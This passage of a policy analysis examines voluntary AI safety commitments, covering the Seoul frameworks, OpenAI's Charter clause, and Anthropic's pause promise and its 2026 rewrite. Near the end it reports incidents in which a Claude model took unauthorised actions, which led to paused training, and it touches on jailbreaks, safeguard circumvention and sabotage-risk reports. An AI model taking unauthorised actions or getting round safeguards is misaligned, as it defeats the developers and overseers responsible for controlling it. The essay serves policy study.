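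The Forum has also worked on common standards, which Asilomar principle 5 presupposed when few existed. By September 2026 it had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, including a brief on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. Its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, released in autumn 2026, describes a method for rating the severity of jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. The Forum has also supported a research fund, financed partly by philanthropists, that awarded more than $9 million in two rounds of grants. One result was a 322-question test of whether AI models can help with laboratory work on viruses.

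This cooperation can help a company fix its own model sooner when a rival tells it about a jailbreak, but it does little to restrain racing. If A and B belonged to the Forum, B might hear about a weakness that A had found. But the agreement would not require A to reveal whether it had run its two-month test, which is the information that matters most in an assurance game. Learning about A's dangerous capabilities might even lead B to take more risks, since Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can do so when they know how capable their rivals are.

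The Forum is also in a weak position to discipline its members. Its board consists of one executive from each of the six companies in the annual report, and its operating revenue was only $3 million in the 2025 financial year.

Some of the cooperation also serves the members' commercial interests. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* cites a Bloomberg report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were using the Forum to share information about distillation, in which a competitor trains a cheaper model on their models' outputs. Preventing this may improve safety, because a copy can lack the original's safeguards. But it also helps three American companies stay ahead of their Chinese rivals, so they are cooperating as part of a race.

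The same three companies now want a separate body to set standards. OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that they were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the body would be modeled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. It would set standards for testing AI models before release and certify outside auditors, which could give rivals the assurance that the Forum does not. But the companies have not explained what it could do to a member that broke the rules. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive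 order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

### Three ways to write better commitments

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, targeted and open to public verification.

A precise commitment would state a goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. The White House text commits the companies to red-teaming but does not specify how much. If it had listed a minimum set of tests, a company could object when a competitor skipped one.

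A targeted commitment would give each company duties that suit its business. Asking a company that trains no models to guard model weights makes little sense. The researchers prefer the White House's 2024 commitments on sexual images made with AI, which gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different kinds of platform.

For verification, the researchers suggest that each company publish a report six months after signing that explains what it did about each promise and whether it changed its conduct or carried on as before. They praise Anthropic's existing web page, which matches its commitments to its actions, but do not treat it as proof of compliance. They disagree with some other companies' accounts, such as Meta's claim that its public releases count as information sharing.

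None of these changes would limit speed. Verification would do the most to reduce corner-cutting, because rivals could see whether a promised test had taken place. But a company's report on itself is weak evidence unless an outsider can check it.

### Standing after the Biden administration

The companies said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". That condition does not depend on who is president. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments "were not undone".

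Congress has not replaced the 2023 commitments either. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, November 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan had released an updated version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would set minimum federal rules for AI. On the most natural reading, the commitments are still in effect in the United States. A company could argue otherwise, because the text does not specify whose regulations would end them, and the European Union's AI Act already imposes duties on some of the same subjects.

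The 2023 commitments now have little force in practice. The officials who promised to use every means available have left, and the White House accord of September 2026 came from a different administration. Only the companies' public promises remain, which critics can still quote against them.

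## The 2024 Seoul commitments to set limits on risk

Sixteen AI companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, at an AI summit that the United Kingdom and South Korea hosted in Seoul. Four more companies signed later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit that defined what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risk it could not keep below that level. This went further than the White House commitments, which required tests but did not specify what a company should do about a bad result.

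### What the companies promised

The original signatories, as listed in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), included most of the leading American developers, along with companies from Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China. They reaffirmed all eight White House promises in a single sentence. The new material is in eight numbered paragraphs:

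| Paragraph | Promise | What each company decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | When to test during training |
| II | Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them | Where to set the thresholds |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Which safeguards to use |
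| IV | Set out what happens at a threshold, and do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below it | Whether the safeguards are good enough |
| V and VI | Keep improving these methods, and assign staff and resources to them | How much to spend |
| VII | Be open about how all this works in practice, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details | When to report |
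| VIII | Explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks, if they do | How much detail to give |

Paragraphs II to IV set out a series of if-then rules. A company names a dangerous ability, sets a threshold at which it would be intolerable without safeguards, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers or better protection against theft, and estimates the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high, the company stops. Anthropic, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The wording is in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

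The promise covers development as well as release, unlike the White House duty to test. A company that follows paragraph IV literally might therefore have to abandon a model during training.

### A promise to stop whatever rivals do

Paragraph IV makes no exception for competition. Suppose developers A and B have both signed the commitments, A's new model crosses A's threshold for biological weapons, and A cannot find safeguards that work. A has promised "not to develop or deploy" the model, even if B is about to release one that is just as dangerous.

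As written, the Seoul promise is stronger than the agreements in Han and colleagues' race model, which bind a developer only if its rival also accepts. It is also much harder to keep, because a company that kept it would act like the model's independent developers, which earn nothing against a careless rival in a short race. The Seoul text includes no sanction that would change this.

Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, particularly welcomed the companies' promise to halt their models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. But the text gives companies ways to avoid halting. They set their own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and METR (2025) observed that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company whose model crosses a threshold could arguably raise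 the threshold, explain why and carry on without breaking its commitment.

Companies do revise these documents often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit of February 2025. On 7 February, days before it opened, the British government added the later signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). By mid-March, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* showed that 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework:

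| | Signed in May 2024 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something else | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published nothing | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. xAI had published only a draft, which it replaced with a final version in August 2025, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. If any of the other 11 missed the deadline, they missed it by about a month at most.

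No other company had published a framework by December 2025, when METR listed the same 12 companies with one and the same six without one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found in July 2026 that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had none more than two years after signing. The index does not cover the other four.

Some of the 12 frameworks also lack the limits that the companies had promised. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found that nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, but only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore put both parts of the promise to stop into their own policies. METR counted only whether such conditions existed, not how firm they were.

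### The Chinese signatories and a separate Chinese pledge

The only Chinese signatories, Zhipu, 01.AI and MiniMax, are among the six companies with nothing to show. Other leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, never signed the Seoul text but signed a domestic one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. The signatories promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. An updated version in July 2025 called for more attention to the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five new companies signed it.

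As Zhang and colleagues describe it, this pledge resembles the White House commitments more than the Seoul ones, because it covers testing and repairs rather than a limit at which a company would stop. The nearest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework is a template for developers to adopt, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025. It recommends extra protection when an AI model approaches a "yellow line" and possible restrictions on development or release when the model crosses a "red line".

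Chinese companies may see less need for a voluntary framework because the law already requires them to register many public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues find that these rules mainly target content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes, and they recommend that regulators make frameworks compulsory.

An American developer therefore has no published framework from a Chinese signatory that it could use to judge when that rival would stop. Chinese companies may still take precautions. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking ability and self-replication without publishing the results. In an assurance game, however, precautions reassure a rival only if the rival can see them.

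### Gemini 2.5 Pro and other disputed releases

The best-known accusation of a breach concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Google released the model in March 2025, it did not publish a model card, the document in which a developer reports what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that Google had promised such reports in Seoul, to the White House and under a G7 code of conduct. Their article and a later one by TIME give this sequence of events:

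- **25 March:** Google released the model, which it described as beating rivals on common benchmarks by "meaningful margins".
- **2 April:** Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming.
- **3 April:** A Google product head said there was no report yet because the release was "experimental". Days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users.
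- **16 April:** Google published a model card with a brief section on safety.
- **28 April:** It added a 17-page document on specific tests, which found significant but not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking.

On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI published. According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

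Whether Google broke the Seoul text is debatable. Paragraph VII has no deadline, so publishing detailed results about five weeks late is not a clear breach. Google's position is weaker on paragraph VIII, which requires a company to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks. In April, Google mentioned only unnamed external testers. In August, it named several to TIME and disclosed that the AI Security Institute had received the model only after release. The Seoul text does not require earlier access, but a government test that starts after release cannot influence the decision to release.

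This shows that Google put the release ahead of the report, not that it skipped its own tests, which the company maintains it ran. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under more pressure than before to be first. If one company publishes its test results five weeks after its model, its competitors have to decide how fast to move without seeing those results.

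OpenAI's compliance was also disputed. It released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first model card. It published no report for GPT-4.1, arguing that this was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. The Seoul text supports that argument, since it covers only models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The July 2023 White House wording also left out models slightly behind the leader's.

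The xAI case is more troubling because it involves a threshold. The company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had promised to share test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's hacking abilities exceeded thresholds in that draft, and that the final version, published a month later, omitted those thresholds. xAI could argue that they never applied because they were only in a draft, but thresholds that are removed soon after a model exceeds them do not restrain the company.

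### What SaferAI found in the frameworks

For SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and her co-authors carried out the most detailed assessment of the 12 frameworks. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published their reasons for each score. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

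They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median | Highest score | Copying every best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

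The 54% is three times the median, which suggests that most companies could promise far more without inventing anything new. But a practice that suits one company may not suit another, and companies behind the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily because they are less likely to have to keep them.

Limits on risk are the main point of the Seoul text, but companies' median score for setting them is the second-lowest of any area, and the top score is the lowest. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what probability of such harm would be too high. Without that figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a model's risk exceeds the limit.

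No company scored more than 50% for its policy on halting development. One reason is discretionary wording. Under xAI's framework, for instance, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system, so leaving the system running can never violate that provision. Executives also usually make the final decision. OpenAI's leaders can accept the remaining risk themselves, and at Anthropic the chief executive and a designated safety officer decide.

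Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had become weaker. Only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the study, and both made parts of them less specific. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but under the new version it only "may" do so. Google DeepMind had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function".

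The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. This is itself a compliance problem, because signatories had promised to publish their reasons when their approach changed. Anthropic did explain its reasons at length in February 2026, when it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

These scores measure the companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework would score better than a careful one with a short framework. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and one of the researchers, Siméon Campos, helped design the method behind it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The exact rankings therefore deserve less weight than the wording the researchers quote, which anyone can check.

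### Limits that move with competitors

Several frameworks measure risk against what rivals are doing. Google DeepMind's revised framework allows it to justify a release by showing that the model adds little risk compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that SaferAI assessed both allowed weaker safeguards if a rival had already released something as dangerous without equivalent protection.

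There is a reasonable argument for this. If B's model already helps people build weapons, A prevents little additional harm by withholding a similar one and may lose customers to B. The Frontier Model Forum has warned that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies whose competitors use weaker safeguards.

However, the argument covers only one release at a time. Suppose companies A and B each have a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each allows itself to release a model up to half a percentage point riskier than its rival's. A releases one at 1.5%, B follows at 2%, A at 2.5% and B at 3%. The risk has tripled in four releases, and neither company has broken its rule. Under a fixed limit of 1.5%, neither could have released a model riskier than A's first.

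Under Meta's wording, the same decline can happen suddenly. Once any company releases a model that enables a particular attack, no later model enables it "uniquely". A single careless release can therefore remove the limit for every company that uses this test.

Making promises conditional on rivals helped agreements work in Han and colleagues' model, but there a developer faced a sanction if it cheated on a rival that had also committed. Under these clauses, each company judges its rivals' safeguards for itself, and nobody penalises it for judging too generously.

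It is also unclear whether the Seoul text permits such clauses. Paragraph IV contains no exception for rivals, but the text lets companies base their thresholds on any "relevant risk factors", and a company could argue that competitors' models are such a factor.

By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought that making strict safety measures depend on what competitors do encouraged a race to the bottom. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, so it is not neutral, but seven outside experts did the grading, and SaferAI had independently documented similar clauses.

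### From voluntary frameworks into law

When the companies signed in Seoul, publishing a framework was voluntary. Since then, lawmakers in several places have made frameworks part of their rules:

| Rule | What developers must do | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | Give regulators a framework with measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act |
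| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed December 2025) | Publish and follow a framework that covers testing and safeguards | Binding on large developers |

These rules supply some of what the Seoul text lacked. A Californian developer that ignores its own framework now risks a fine as well as bad publicity. The EU Code also applies to a company that did not keep its Seoul promise. Mistral signed the Code, according to the Future of Life Institute, so if its models are powerful enough for the requirement to apply, it must give regulators a framework even though it has not published one. Meta declined to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

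However, the sanction in SB 53 is weak. A fine of $1 million is very small for a company that expects a new model to earn billions, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Punishing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, because a company cannot break a promise that it "may" do something. The EU's requirement for measurable levels of risk should help counter this.

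### How much of this the summit caused

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, and a company published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as signatories that had detailed policies before the summit, so the summit cannot have caused those policies.

The Seoul commitments probably did prompt many of the other nine frameworks. All nine appeared in the ten months between the summit and mid-March 2025, and no other signatory published one in the nine months after that. This looks more like companies meeting a deadline they had agreed to than frameworks spreading from company to company, which would probably have led to a few more after the deadline. METR also describes IBM's and Samsung's documents as responses to the Seoul commitments.

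Signing made no visible difference in China, where neither the signatories nor large non-signatories such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have published a framework. Some Western companies might have published frameworks even without the summit, to prepare for regulation or to match Anthropic and OpenAI.

The summit's influence on the law is harder to establish, because legislators could have taken the idea directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Still, a practice that 12 companies already follow is easier to require than one that three follow, and the industry can less easily call it impractical.

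A company can publish a framework without slowing down. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that frameworks affect releases. It describes how several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This is how an if-then rule should work, and the safeguards presumably took time and money. But the companies still released the models, and the report does not attribute the safeguards to the Seoul commitments. It is hard to find any public case of a signatory abandoning a model because of paragraph IV.

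## Company promises that depend on rivals: OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's pause commitment

Some company promises depend on what rivals do, unlike the promise companies signed in Seoul not to deploy a model they could not make safe, whatever their rivals did. In 2018 OpenAI promised to leave the race if a careful competitor was about to win it. In 2026 Anthropic replaced a promise to pause even if its competitors did not with new ones that require a delay only when its competitors are far behind or have strong safeguards.

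### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and it worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety. To avoid this, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project under four conditions:

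- The project is "value-aligned", a term the Charter does not define.
- It is safety-conscious.
- It is close to building AGI. OpenAI's example of a typical trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years.
- It will get there before OpenAI does.

OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements, so the other project would also have to consent. The Charter names no outside judge, which leaves OpenAI to decide whether a competitor qualifies. By contrast, OpenAI's October 2025 agreement with Microsoft provides for an independent panel to verify any claim by the company that it has reached AGI.

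The promise addresses a real danger, since Armstrong and colleagues found that a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Suppose developer A is six weeks ahead of developer B and plans to skip a two-month safety test because B would overtake it in that time. If B stops competing, A can run the test and still finish first. But B would have to give up when it is close to winning, and it gets nothing in return under the Charter.

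The conditions are also hard to meet when companies are closely matched. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). With a two-year window, several companies could qualify at once, and each could expect to be first. In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. A chief executive who believes that is unlikely to conclude that a rival will build it first.

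OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it kept the wording unchanged through at least 2025. In a February 2023 essay, Altman cited it as one of the features of OpenAI's structure that should align its incentives with a good outcome. The clause came closest to a test that November, when, according to Reuters, the directors who had just dismissed Altman approached Amodei about merging the two companies. Amodei declined, and there is no public evidence that the directors were acting on the Charter. The promise has not visibly restrained OpenAI, but OpenAI has not clearly broken it either, because nobody has shown that a rival met the conditions.

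### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from an AI company, in September 2023. The policy matched capability levels to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels. If a model was about to reach a capability level whose safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment until they were. In a later version, quoted in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the company promised "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

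Anthropic's promise to pause always had exceptions. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for global catastrophe. The October 2024 version went much further, allowing weaker safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. This exception was in a footnote. Williams and Freund think that many people took the promise as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

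Some evidence suggests that the policy changed what the company did. In its announcement of the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build classifiers, filters that block dangerous questions and answers. It needed them to meet the third safety level, which it activated in May 2025. Anthropic is describing its own conduct, but it names a specific piece of work and the requirement that prompted it.

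Anthropic also adjusted the requirements over time. According to the version history on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), a 2024 review found several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. The company then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated the third level, it narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from users getting around the safeguards, which they could do without stealing the model.

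A model would cross the next threshold, for AI research, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then have to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but added that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that included neither the threshold nor the duty attached to it.

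### Why the company withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. The company mainly argued that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on without strong protection, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

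The announcement gave three further reasons. Test results had been ambiguous, so Anthropic often could not show whether a model was dangerous or safe. Governments had been slow to act. Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for a single company, since the research organisation RAND considered its own highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause.

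The main argument is stronger against a long pause than a short one. A company with a three-month lead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead, but not for a year. The argument also holds only if the industry is safer with Anthropic near the front. Any developer that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

### What replaced the promise

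Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ greatly for AI that can dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer of such a model make a strong argument that even a state-backed team could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing it. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour and published reports. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

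Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. Anthropic has met some of them. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters, about three months ahead of its target. The system had to match or beat the combined efforts of the outside hackers Anthropic pays to find such flaws.

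The company must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it is going ahead with them. If a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important evidence, an outside expert must review the full version. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks other developers already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report.

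These duties concern disclosure, and a company can publish a frank report about a dangerous model and still release it. Only an appendix on competitors contains promises to delay:

| Scenario | Conditions | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
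| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

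The most likely kind of race falls between these scenarios. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all within months of a highly capable model. One rival has published a convincing case for its safety, and the second has published nothing. Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence about the second rival, so it has no duty to delay.

The requirement for evidence about every competitor is hard to meet. In the earlier assurance game, being careful was the better choice only for a developer at least 87.5% confident that its rival would be careful. Suppose there are three rivals, each with an independent 95% chance of being careful, and mutual care brings its benefits only if all three are. The chance of that is 0.95³, or about 86%, which is just below the threshold.

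Anthropic's new promises resemble the conditional agreements in Han and colleagues' race model, but the model's agreements took effect for both developers at once and carried a sanction. Under the appendix, Anthropic waits for evidence that its competitors are already careful. If every company adopted the same rule and none had its safeguards ready, each could wait for the others indefinitely. Anthropic also decides for itself whether a scenario applies and faces no set penalty if it judges wrongly.

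### Changes later in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. The scenarios and promises in the table stayed the same in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, but there were important changes to the text around them.

In April, version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic could pause in other circumstances too. Under version 3.4, the company "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This language leaves Anthropic free to pause but does not require it to, and the company described it as a clarification.

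Anthropic also rewrote the definition of "highly capable", on which both promises to delay depend. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. By July the definition was met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress had reached double its earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research, and was likely to accelerate further. For example, if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

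A further clarification in July excluded cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress constant. This narrower definition makes the promises to delay harder to trigger.

Even so, Anthropic soon decided that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026 in which the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The filing is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic had redefined the threshold to avoid ever crossing it.

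Anthropic may have been slow to conclude that its models had crossed the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Under the 2025 policy, a model that crossed a similar threshold would have needed security strong enough to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. Without that security, Anthropic would have had to pause or use its exception for careless rivals. Version 3.4 lists such security only as a recommendation for the industry. The rewrite removed a requirement that could have applied to Anthropic's next models less than a year later.

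### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its own clause on rivals in April 2025, when it updated its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first:

- confirm that the situation has really changed
- judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
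- acknowledge the adjustment publicly
- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The last condition prevents the step-by-step decline described in the previous section, but only if OpenAI judges the rival's safeguards correctly. Public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders know when OpenAI had used the clause. Anthropic's 2024 exception was looser because it could apply before a rival had released anything.

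Google DeepMind took a position close to Anthropic's a year before Anthropic did. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The framework did not list conditions like OpenAI's.

The policies differ most when nobody knows what a rival is doing. OpenAI then has to keep its full safeguards, because it cannot confirm that the rival has released something dangerous. Anthropic keeps its current safeguards but has no duty to delay for stronger ones, because it lacks strong evidence that its rivals are careful. Williams and Freund describe a matching change in Anthropic's policy, which used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones and tightens them if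 rivals are careful or far behind. Since companies reveal little about their safety work, the safeguards a policy starts with may matter more than its exceptions.

### A broken promise or a better one?

Critics say Anthropic won trust by appearing to bind itself, then released itself from the promise just as its models approached the point where it might require a costly pause. Williams and Freund think the change makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act, which another published report will not do. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

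Defenders answer that Anthropic was never likely to stop for long while its rivals carried on, so admitting this was more honest. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but on balance came to agree. They point out that the company did not lower any safeguard already in use, and that the old exception would have rewarded it for arguing that a dangerous model added little to the risk from its rivals' models.

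Game theory gives the defenders some support, because a conditional promise suits an assurance game better than a promise to be careful whatever rivals do. But the conditional promise is credible only if Anthropic prefers mutual care to winning. A company that preferred to win could make the same promise and then argue that its conditions had not been met.

Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a careful company can also improve its rivals by example. When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could spread safeguards that are easy to adopt without any agreement, but it is less likely to spread a long pause, because a rival could exploit the pause instead of copying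 it.

### What Anthropic did without the promise

In the months after it withdrew the promise, Anthropic slowed down several times. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported in September that the company had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in response to two incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI had already revealed a similar pause. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet security criteria before returning.

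On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the models' alignment and protect their weights better, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. It had already held back general releases of new models until its misuse filters improved. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Anthropic is also testing a two-week wait before it uses a new frontier-advancing model to help develop the next ones.

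Amodei presented these steps as voluntary, not as duties under the appendix, and proposed binding rules alongside them. The steps show that Anthropic can slow down alone without having promised to, which weakens the claim that the rewrite freed it from all restraint. They also show that the February argument does not rule out short pauses.

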